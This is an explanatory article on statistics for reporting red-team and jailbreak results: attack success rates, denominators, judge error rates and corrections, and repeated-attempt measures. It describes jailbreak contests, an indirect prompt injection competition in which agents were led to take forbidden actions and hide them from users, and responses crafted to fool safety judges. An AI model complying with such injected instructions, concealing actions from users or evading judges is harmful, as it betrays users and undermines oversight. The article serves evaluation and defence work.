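# Statistical measures for reporting red-team and jailbreak test results

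## Red-team tests and the questions their results must answer

A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave in a way its makers forbid. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and was used in cybersecurity before it reached AI (CSET, 2025). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to rely on them. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-team tests, and raises the concern that some are more for show than for reducing risk.

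Every form of test repeats the same cycle. The tester picks an attack goal, which is a forbidden output or action to obtain, and makes an attempt by sending the model an input. The model responds, and a judge, which can be a person, a written rule or another model, decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. Each success is called a break, and an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse is called a jailbreak. At the end, the tester counts the breaks. The share of attack goals achieved is the attack success rate (ASR), though studies differ considerably in what they use as the numerator and denominator.

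### Forms of test

The simplest test sends a fixed list of harmful requests to every model. AdvBench, a widely used public list, has 520 requests, and HarmBench, another public list, has 400. Using the same list makes the models' results comparable, but it cannot expose a weakness that nobody thought to test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed suites help comparison, but it uses an attacking model that writes new prompts during the run to find new failures.

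In an adaptive campaign, the attacker, who may be a human expert, reads each response and chooses the next attempt accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a key advantage over benchmarks, because a red team can look for the worst behaviour of the particular system it is testing. But as Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Reports therefore need to state the trial unit, which is whatever counts as one independent test, such as a response, a prompt or a whole campaign.

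Staffing also changes the result. *Application*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, compares fifty testers who each spend an hour across many attack categories with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single category. Both teams work fifty hours in total, but the fifty testers cover more categories and the five experts find harder attacks, so a low count means something different for each team.

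Some red-team tests are run as public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instruction reaches the model through data it reads, not from its user. A program checked whether the model had carried out the forbidden action, and a second judge scored the model's final reply, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to count as a break. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions for judging, and 8,648 breaks.

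The success rate in the red-teaming contest depends on the denominator, and was 3.2% when divided by chats and 12.8% when divided by submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts and report rates from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. Participants could switch models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the totals, so each model's rate reflects both its weakness and the effort participants put into attacking it. The organisers disguised the models' names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, which makes the ranking more credible than the percentages. The contest now recurs, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

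A bug bounty pays people for finding flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, defined here as a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the program's biosafety questions. OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. The outcome is whether anyone wins, and the terms provide no way to calculate a rate from the failed attempts.

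Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof". One reproducible break shows that the flaw exists, so no denominator is needed. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs.

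CSET goes further and holds that red teaming of language models, as now practised, yields no quantifiable results about risk. That is too strong for a fixed set of prompts. If the tester reports which attacks the prompts represent, how many responses the model gave to each and how the judge decided, then the count, even if it is zero, estimates a definite quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Repeated campaigns can also yield measurements, with each campaign as one unit. A competition falls between these cases because it produces real counts, but its participants determine the denominator.

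### From counts to probabilities

In an invented example, a developer sends 520 harmful prompts to an old model and takes one response to each. The judge scores 4 breaks, an observed rate of 0.77%. The developer then sends the same prompts to the model's successor and gets a clean result, with no breaks and an observed rate of zero. Because each prompt gets one response, the rates are the same whether the tester counts prompts or responses.

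Nobody cares about these 520 responses for their own sake. The developer wants to know each model's true break rate, the rate that an endless supply of similar prompts would reveal. Getting there takes a probability model, a rule that assigns a probability to every result the test could have had. The usual one for counts is the binomial. Suppose every prompt has the same probability *p* of breaking the model, and the outcome on one prompt has no bearing on the next. Then the probability of exactly *k* breaks in *n* prompts is

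P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The part in square brackets counts the ways to place *k* breaks among *n* prompts, and the rest is the probability of any one such arrangement. For a clean result (*k* = 0), the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Neither assumption is quite true. Some prompts are far more likely to succeed than others, and benchmark authors often write groups of prompts from one template. A surprising result can come from bad luck or a false hypothesis, but Lew (2019) warns in *A reckless guide to P-values*, a chapter for pharmacologists, that people forget it can also come from a wrong statistical model.

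A hypothesis here is a claim about *p*, such as "the true break rate is 1%". Four such hypotheses imply the following for the two results in the example.

| True break rate | Probability of 0 breaks in 520 | Probability of 4 breaks in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.18% |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 14.2% |
| 1% | 0.54% | 16.8% |
| 2% | 0.003% | 1.4% |

Each row of the table gives the probabilities of different results at one fixed rate, and these add up to 100% over all 521 possible counts. Reading down a column compares the probability of one result at different rates. Read this way, the same numbers are called likelihoods, and they need not add up to any particular total. *Likelihoods*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains that a likelihood is meaningful only in comparison with other likelihoods. The 59.4% in the first row is therefore the probability of a clean test if the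 new model's rate is 0.1%, not the probability that its rate is 0.1%.

The last term is odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% equals odds of 4 to 1.

### Royall's three questions

In a 1997 book, the statistician Richard Royall separated three questions that people tend to confuse: what the data are evidence for, what to believe, and what to do. For the new model's clean result, we can assume for simplicity that the true rate is either 1%, which would be unacceptable, or 0.1%, which would be tolerable.

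Dividing 59.4% by 0.54% shows that the clean result is about 110 times as probable if the rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 1%. Under the law of likelihood, this likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data support the first rate over the second. It depends on the probability model and the two hypotheses, not on anyone's prior opinion. It compares only these two rates, and a rate of 0.01% would fit the clean result better than either.

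What someone believes after the test also depends on what they believed before it. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, state that the odds after seeing the data (the posterior odds) equal the odds before (the prior odds) multiplied by the Bayes factor, which for two fixed rates is the likelihood ratio. Someone who started at even odds ends at 110 to 1 for the tolerable rate, a probability of about 99%. With the same test result, someone who had watched earlier models fail and started at 50 to 1 against it ends at roughly 2.2 to 1 in favor, or 69%.

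The decision to deploy depends on how harmful each possible error would be, as well as on the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur defines a loss ratio, the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and derives the rule that a model should be deployed only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than one over the loss ratio. With a loss ratio of 100, the person who began at even odds deploys, because their odds of 1 to 110 are just below the limit of 1 to 100, while the sceptic waits. With a loss ratio of 1,000, both wait.

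Significance tests, as most people use them, address the third question differently. The tester fixes a decision rule in advance and works out how often it would err. Suppose the rule is "release the model only if the 520-prompt test is clean". A model with a true rate of 1% would pass 0.54% of the time, about once in 186 tests. A model with a rate of 0.1% would fail 41% of the time, and the developer would hold it back needlessly. Both figures describe the rule over many uses, not the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who set out this approach in 1933, wanted rules that ensure that "in the long-run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong" (quoted in *Error control*, another chapter of the online textbook).

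Writers use the terms for statistical tests inconsistently. Lew calls the Neyman–Pearson procedure a hypothesis test and reserves "significance test" for Ronald Fisher's practice of reading the p-value as a graded index of evidence. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen, if the hypothesis under test is true. On Fisher's reading, it partly describes the evidence in the data. Researchers commonly blend the two approaches by computing a p-value, comparing it with 0.05 and announcing a verdict. The threshold makes this a decision rule, which controls how often errors occur.

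*A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) adopts Royall's division in full, using likelihood ratios for evidence, Bayesian methods for belief and Neyman–Pearson tests for action. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), concedes only that the division sounds sensible at first. Chugg and colleagues describe Mayo's tradition as holding that evidence for a claim is strong when the method would rarely produce such support if the claim were false. On that view, error rates matter for judging evidence as well as for choosing actions. The disagreement matters most when testers stop at a convenient moment or choose afterwards what to report. For a set of 520 prompts that the developer fixed beforehand, it is mostly about terminology.

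### What developers and regulators ask

A developer who has just patched a model wants to know whether the fix worked. They can compare the old and new models on the same prompts and might find 4 breaks before the patch and 0 after. But if the engineers trained the new model on the four prompts that broke the old one, the second result may show only that they fixed those four prompts. The developer needs fresh prompts to find out whether the underlying break rate fell.

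The developer also wants to know where the weakness is, and the rate hardly helps with that. The developer can learn more from the four responses, what they have in common, and any similar failures a red team can find. A campaign or bounty with no usable denominator can serve this purpose better than a benchmark.

A regulator asks whether the new model's risk is below some limit, which doesn't require a comparison with the old model. The regulator must instead specify the limit, the kind of harm it applies to, and how bad a wrong decision would be in either direction. The company and the regulator may also count different results as successful attacks. CSET notes that companies may care most about product safety, including banned content, while national-security bodies care about society-wide harm.

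Comparing two models also takes much more data than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that if a model's true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%. Having an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has halved that rate takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. A test of 520 prompts can therefore satisfy a regulator whose limit is 1% but be far too small for the developer to judge whether the fix worked. Tighter limits require more prompts. At a limit of 0.1%, the same standard takes about 3,000 clean prompts, and a model exactly at that limit would pass the 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

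## What an attack success rate measures and how judging errors distort it

Those sample sizes are valid only if people agree on what counts as a break and the judge makes no errors. Neither is a safe assumption, and changing the prompts, settings or judge can move a reported rate by tens of percentage points.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. Red teamers often make the equivalent of a comparison between two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on the old one, which would not be acceptable in a serious trial.

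In this framework, three choices determine what an attack success rate estimates. The success criteria specify which responses count as the forbidden behaviour. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests the test prompts are meant to represent. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, can use and can spend. Together, these choices make a threat model precise enough to define the true probability that an attack succeeds. The test only approximates them, using a judge in place of the success criteria, a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution, and one particular set-up in place of the conditions.

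Comparing two attack success rates requires conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they are meant to measure are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported a rate of 89% for its own attack, which was allowed 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival attack that was allowed one. The comparison also requires measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own quantity. A confidence interval establishes neither, because it accounts only for sampling error.

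In the running example, comparing the old and new models is coherent as long as the developer used the same settings and success criteria for both. The comparison's validity depends on the prompts and the judge.

### Prompts that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large published comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. In that comparison, the prompts had success rates of 31% on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant, even without a jailbreak. In some categories, such as adult content, the rates were 80% to 94%. One adult-content prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

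In the political category, the published study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reviewers classified two of the category's ten prompts as harmless, seven as borderline, and one as impossible to answer without clearly violating OpenAI's policy. A model could therefore score 90% without a clear violation by answering the other nine. Someone else might classify the seven borderline prompts differently than the reviewers did, but a rate that depends on such judgments is a poor measure of safety.

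Harmless prompts can also make a model look safer. If 100 of the 520 prompts in the running example were harmless and the judge correctly counted none of the answers to them as breaks, the old model's 4 breaks would come from only 420 harmful prompts. Its rate on those prompts would be 0.95% instead of 0.77%.

A precise definition of success does not guarantee a meaningful attack success rate either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting rate would not measure how often attacks produce unsafe responses.

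### How much the settings matter

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied details such as the chat formatting and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. It was 47% when they left out the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model.

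The attacks have settings too, and papers tend to report the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to publish alongside it:

Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Union Coverage = prompts broken by at least one configuration / all prompts tested

A VSM of 0 means every configuration did equally well, and a value near 1 means the best result is far from typical. Maple's team tried two families of attack on the same 100 HarmBench prompts, one with 9 configurations and one with 36.

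| Configurations | Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| 9 | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| 36 | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| 36 | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| 36 | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

For the 9-configuration family, the coverage figures combine only the three longest-running configurations. The bottom row is the most troubling for a defender, because testing Llama-3.1-8B with only the best configuration would show 17% of the prompts to be vulnerable, while an attacker who tried all 36 configurations would break 43%. On Mistral-7B, the same family's headline rate of 81% is about five times its average.

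Under the framework, these are different quantities because their conditions differ. The best rate describes an attacker who already knows the right setting, the mean describes one who picks a setting at random, and Union Coverage describes one who tries every setting. The VSM and Union Coverage also depend on which configurations the tester includes. Adding useless configurations lowers the mean and so raises the VSM, even though the attacks are unchanged. Adding any configuration can raise Union Coverage but never lower it. Both measures are therefore hard to interpret without the list of configurations.

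### Same responses, different judges

The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted a response as a break if it contained no listed refusal phrase. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger language model applied a written rubric covering whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

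One attack family succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric. The researchers read 50 of the final responses and found that 31 merely restated the request, without a refusal phrase or any help.

Another attack scored zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric, so the rubric was not always the strictest judge. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. Two judges may be applying different definitions of success (a problem of coherence) or making different mistakes with the same definition (a problem of validity). Only independent labels on individual responses can tell these apart, and the study had only some informal reading. Its rubric judge also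 helped steer some of the attacks. The experiment therefore shows that 96.0% is far too high for that attack family, but it does not establish 2.7% as the true rate.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models and asked five judge models from five companies to re-score 6,840 responses that an initial scorer had flagged. Four of the judges confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5% of these responses. The fifth confirmed 20.0%. The success rates for attacks that all three models faced therefore depend on how many votes make a break:

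| Model | At least 1 vote | At least 3 votes | At least 4 votes (the study's rule) | All 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 comes out as the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 change places, with Opus 4.8 looking worse if one or two votes are enough and Fable 5.1 looking worse if the rule requires three or more. (Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacking model, which muddies that comparison further.)

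The same study shows how the choice of denominator changes a success rate. Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56.1% of the attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8, and an empty response can never count as a break. For one attack family, the success rates were 5.02% for Fable 5 and 8.52% for Opus 4.8 across all attempts, but 9.74% and 10.13% across attempts that drew a response. A regulator concerned with how much harmful text reaches the public should use all attempts, since empty responses contain none, while an engineer who wants to know how well the model resists when it responds should use only the answered ones.

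### What a judge's mistakes do to the count

Suppose everyone agrees on the success criteria, and careful people could apply them correctly given enough time. Let *a* be the true share of responses that are breaks. The judge's sensitivity, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real breaks that it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

Real breaks make up a share *a* of all responses, so the ones that the judge catches add TPR × *a* to the reported rate. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − *a* and add FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, the test will therefore report

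expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can invent a difference between two equally safe systems. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply the following for every 100 responses:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaks | 50 | 50 |
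| Real breaks that the judge flags | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most of its mistakes on A are misses and most of those on B are false alarms. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference. Judges' errors can also differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made on other models.

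At a true rate of 50%, missed breaks and false positives partly cancel out. Breaks are usually much rarer in a safety test, so almost every response is harmless and false positives outnumber missed breaks. In the running example, a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly record about five breaks in 520 harmless responses (0.01 × 520 = 5.2). The old model had 4 recorded breaks. Under such a judge, a flawless model would have at least 4 recorded breaks 76% of the time, so the old model's 4 are not evidence of a weakness until someone reads the responses and confirms the breaks.

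The judge's false-positive rate on the new model is probably well below 1%, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the model's harmless responses would return a clean result in only 0.54% of tests. The rate could be this low because the judge is good, or because the new model refuses in a style that is easier to recognise. In the second case, the fall from 4 breaks to 0 may reflect a change in wording rather than in safety.

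Missed breaks are the greater worry in a clean result. A model with a true break rate of 1% would pass the 520-prompt test 0.54% of the time if the judge caught every break, but about 35% of the time if it caught one in five. Sensitivity that low is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge monitoring AI agents that handled customer transactions caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. The study concludes that a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless independent human labels show how much the judge misses.

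When true breaks are rare, a judge's false positives can outnumber them. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, estimate that the pattern-matching judges built into most red-teaming tools have a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a false-positive rate of about 0.3, because harmless replies from modern models often contain the phrases these judges search for. If 1% of 10,000 attempts are true breaks, such a judge flags 90 of the 100 real ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 3,060 reported breaks, or about 3%, are real. At a true rate of 5%, the share rises to 14%.

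The odds form from the previous section gives the same answer more quickly. A flag is three times as likely on a real break as on a harmless response (0.9 / 0.3), so it turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 3 to 99.

Noumi and colleagues suggest sending the flagged responses to a second judge. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, a second judge would raise the share of flagged responses that are real breaks from 14% to 57% at a true rate of 5%, and from 3% to about 20% at a true rate of 1%. This only works if the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Two judges that prompt the same underlying model tend to fail on the same responses, so the second adds very little. A second judge also cannot catch breaks that the first one missed.

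Some responses never get a proper verdict, for example because the provider blocked them or the judge returned an error. Noumi and colleagues found that red-teaming tools often record these as failed attacks. They expect such responses to be real breaks more often than average, because a successful attack is especially likely to trigger a block, but they have not measured this. If a tool records 30% of real breaks as failed attacks in this way, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 has an effective sensitivity of 0.63. A report should count these responses as a separate category, which takes little effort.

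False positives also accumulate when a single success in many attempts counts as achieving a goal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would still be credited with about 39.5% of its goals after 50 attempts at each. By the same arithmetic, 36 configurations that never work would give a Union Coverage of about 30%. Maple's team relied on an automated classifier, so false positives may account for some of their coverage.

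### How accurate judges are under attack

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary responses and find that it agrees well with people. Judges do worse on the strange responses that jailbreaks produce.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from five attacks on four open-weight models, and people scored each one from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, many of the judges did little better. One judge's accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Changing a judge's threshold didn't help, because the judges could hardly rank harmful responses above harmless ones. Agreement among the judges didn't guarantee accuracy either, since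 they were nearly unanimous and wrong on several kinds of request.

The "coin flip" accuracy applies only to hard cases. To save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This removed all the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right and which make up most of a typical test. The accuracy figures therefore can't serve as the TPR and FPR for a whole test, and the study can't show how many breaks the flagging judge missed. The study's evidence that success rates are inflated is stronger. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed, the attack that had looked most successful against one model fell to last place.

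Errors in the other direction can make an unsafe model look safe. When Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the responses in a dataset in *Know Thy Judge*, the share of harmful responses that a judge missed rose by as much as 0.24. When the responses were designed to fool the judge, some judges classified every harmful response as safe.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses. The judges' reported success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though all four models in the second comparison were versions of the same original. This shows that using one judge throughout doesn't make a comparison fair, although it can't show which judge was wrong without human labels.

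*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, an industry benchmark published in October 2026, reports that its chosen combination of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the combinations tested. If those rates applied uniformly, a perfectly safe system would have a measured attack success rate of 37.9%, and a system with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 42.5%. The benchmark's documentation cautions against reading its absolute rates as precise estimates. The benchmark instead grades each system against a fixed reference, which is meant to cancel errors common to both. The documentation notes that these errors may not cancel if the judges err more on some systems than on others.

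Whether a judgment counts as a false positive depends on how people label borderline responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judging methods with human labels, counts partial successes as breaks. A developer who counted only full compliance would find more false positives with the same judge and the same responses. The study also used a judge model without safety training because ordinary models sometimes refuse to judge harmful material, which is another source of error.

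### Correcting for the judge

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

*a* = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It recovers the true rate for both systems above, giving (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for B.

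The correction works less well when breaks are rare. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected rate for the old model's 4 breaks in 520 is (0.0077 − 0.01) / 0.89, or −0.26%. A negative rate is impossible, so the convention is to report zero. The data show only that the judge flagged fewer responses than we would expect from its false positives alone.

In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly. Testers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have scored, and this brings in new uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With *p* for the reported rate, *n* for the number of responses in the test, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the numbers of harmless responses and real breaks in the calibration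 set, it is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term inside the brackets is the ordinary sampling error of the test, and the others come from not knowing the FPR and the TPR exactly. When breaks are rare, *a*² is tiny, so almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the FPR. If the developer estimated the 1% false-positive rate from 200 harmless responses, the standard error of the old model's corrected rate (the typical size of its random error) would be about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if both rates were known exactly. To reduce it, the developer would need to label more harmless responses, because running more prompts would hardly help.

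Lee and colleagues checked the method in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, the same as the pattern-matching judges. With 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels, 95% intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Since the correction needs human labels anyway, a tester might do better to drop the judge and use the labels to measure the break rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth keeping, assuming that it can score an unlimited number of responses for free. If it is equally accurate on breaks and on harmless responses, their condition reduces to

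TPR(1 − TPR) / (TPR − FPR)² ≤ *a*(1 − *a*)

If the true attack success rate is 50%, a judge that is about 85% accurate is enough. If the true rate is 1%, the judge has to be right about 99% of the time, which is far more accurate than the studies of jailbreak judges report. Lee and colleagues tried seven judge models on a large set of human preferences between chatbot responses, and none met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark. So when successful attacks are rare, a developer may learn more from a few hundred responses read by people than from many thousands scored by a model.

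The correction remains valid when breaks are more common in the calibration set than in the test, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that people confirmed, as in the coin-flip study, isn't valid in that case because the share depends on how common breaks are. This method also ignores the breaks that the judge missed.

But the error rates often differ between systems. Suppose a tester in the earlier example had pooled the calibration data from systems A and B and used the average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23 for both. The corrected rates would be 38.3% for A and 61.7% for B. The two systems are equally safe, but the correction would widen the false gap between them from 14 points to 23.

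*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) addresses this failure. The amplification comes from dividing by TPR − FPR, called Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Halving *J* doubles the bias from any mismatch in the error rates and quadruples the variance. In a case study with biology exam questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong one. The same algebra applies to jailbreak tests, and the evidence from Beyer's team suggests that jailbreak judges also perform differently across models.

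Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for every model and the difference in *J* between the models being compared, each with an interval. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the same judge error rates should not be used for both models. Even if it includes zero, sharing error rates may be unsafe, because a small calibration set can easily miss a real difference. An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the break rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's flag rate differs between that sample and the full test. It is more reliable with weak judges, but it needs labelled responses from each model.

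Given these weaknesses, it is safer to report a corrected rate alongside the raw one than in place of it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assigned job, takes this approach. A program verifies some violations, which gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on the judge. *ScopeBench* reports this bound and the total including the judge's unadjusted verdicts as its main results, and includes the corrected figure as a check on how much the judge's errors could matter.

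The UK government's AI Security Institute takes a different approach, which is to estimate the system and the judge together. As the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains, model judges tend to favour responses from their own model family and can prefer longer ones or a particular style. The institute's method is a regression in which each possible influence on a score gets its own coefficient. For a yes-or-no verdict, a simple version would be

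log-odds of a "break" verdict = β₀ + β₁ × (model judge, not human) + β₂ × (length of response) + β₃ × (judge and system from the same family)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A β₁ above zero means that the model judge reports breaks more readily than people do, and β₃ measures any favouritism separately. The full paper, *Skewed Score* (2025), fits such models with Bayesian methods, which give each coefficient a range of plausible values. It also extends the models to cover differences between individual judges and test items. These models can show why a judge errs, which the Rogan–Gladen formula cannot. However, the paper demonstrates the approach only on simulated data, and applying it to real data would still require people to score some of the responses.

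A test as small as the running example hardly needs these methods. The developer can read the old model's 4 flagged responses in a few minutes and discard any false positives. Missed breaks are harder to find, because they could be anywhere among the other 516 responses or the new model's 520. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defence. That is enough to expose a very inaccurate judge, but if 1% of the unflagged responses were breaks, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. Reading all 1,036 is tedious but feasible. Reviewers should read past the opening lines, because in a small sample of confirmed breaks, Franco found that about a fifth began like a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker had asked for.

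## How success rates grow with repeated attempts, time and money

Reading every response would show how often each model gave a harmful answer when the developer sent each prompt once, but attackers can send the same prompt repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth, and an attacker may need only one success.

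ASR@N is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves at least once in *N* attempts. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

P(at least one break) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all the prompts. The average *p* is not enough to calculate it, as three invented sets of prompts show. Each has a one-attempt success rate of 1%.

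| Break rates of the prompts | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt breaks 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| A tenth of the prompts break 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of the prompts always break, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Further attempts at a prompt that has already succeeded don't raise ASR@N, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in N attempts. The rate therefore keeps rising only while some of the remaining prompts can still succeed. For a given average success rate per attempt, ASR@N is highest when every prompt has the same chance of success and lowest when each prompt succeeds either always or never.

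In the running example, the old model broke on 4 of 520 prompts with one response to each. If 0.77% is its true average rate, its ASR@100 could be anything from 0.77%, if the same four prompts always break, to 54%, if all 520 are equally weak. The test can't narrow this range because it took only one response per prompt. The new model's clean result leaves similar uncertainty, since it is also compatible with a true rate of 0.1%, which would give an ASR@100 of 9.5% if spread evenly across prompts.

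### Attacks with different numbers of attempts

The comparison of 89% with 31% in the previous section has this flaw. One attack collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 model settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The other attack got one response per request, although it had gone through 500 versions of each prompt to reach the final one. A fairer comparison would have judged responses to 392 of those versions.

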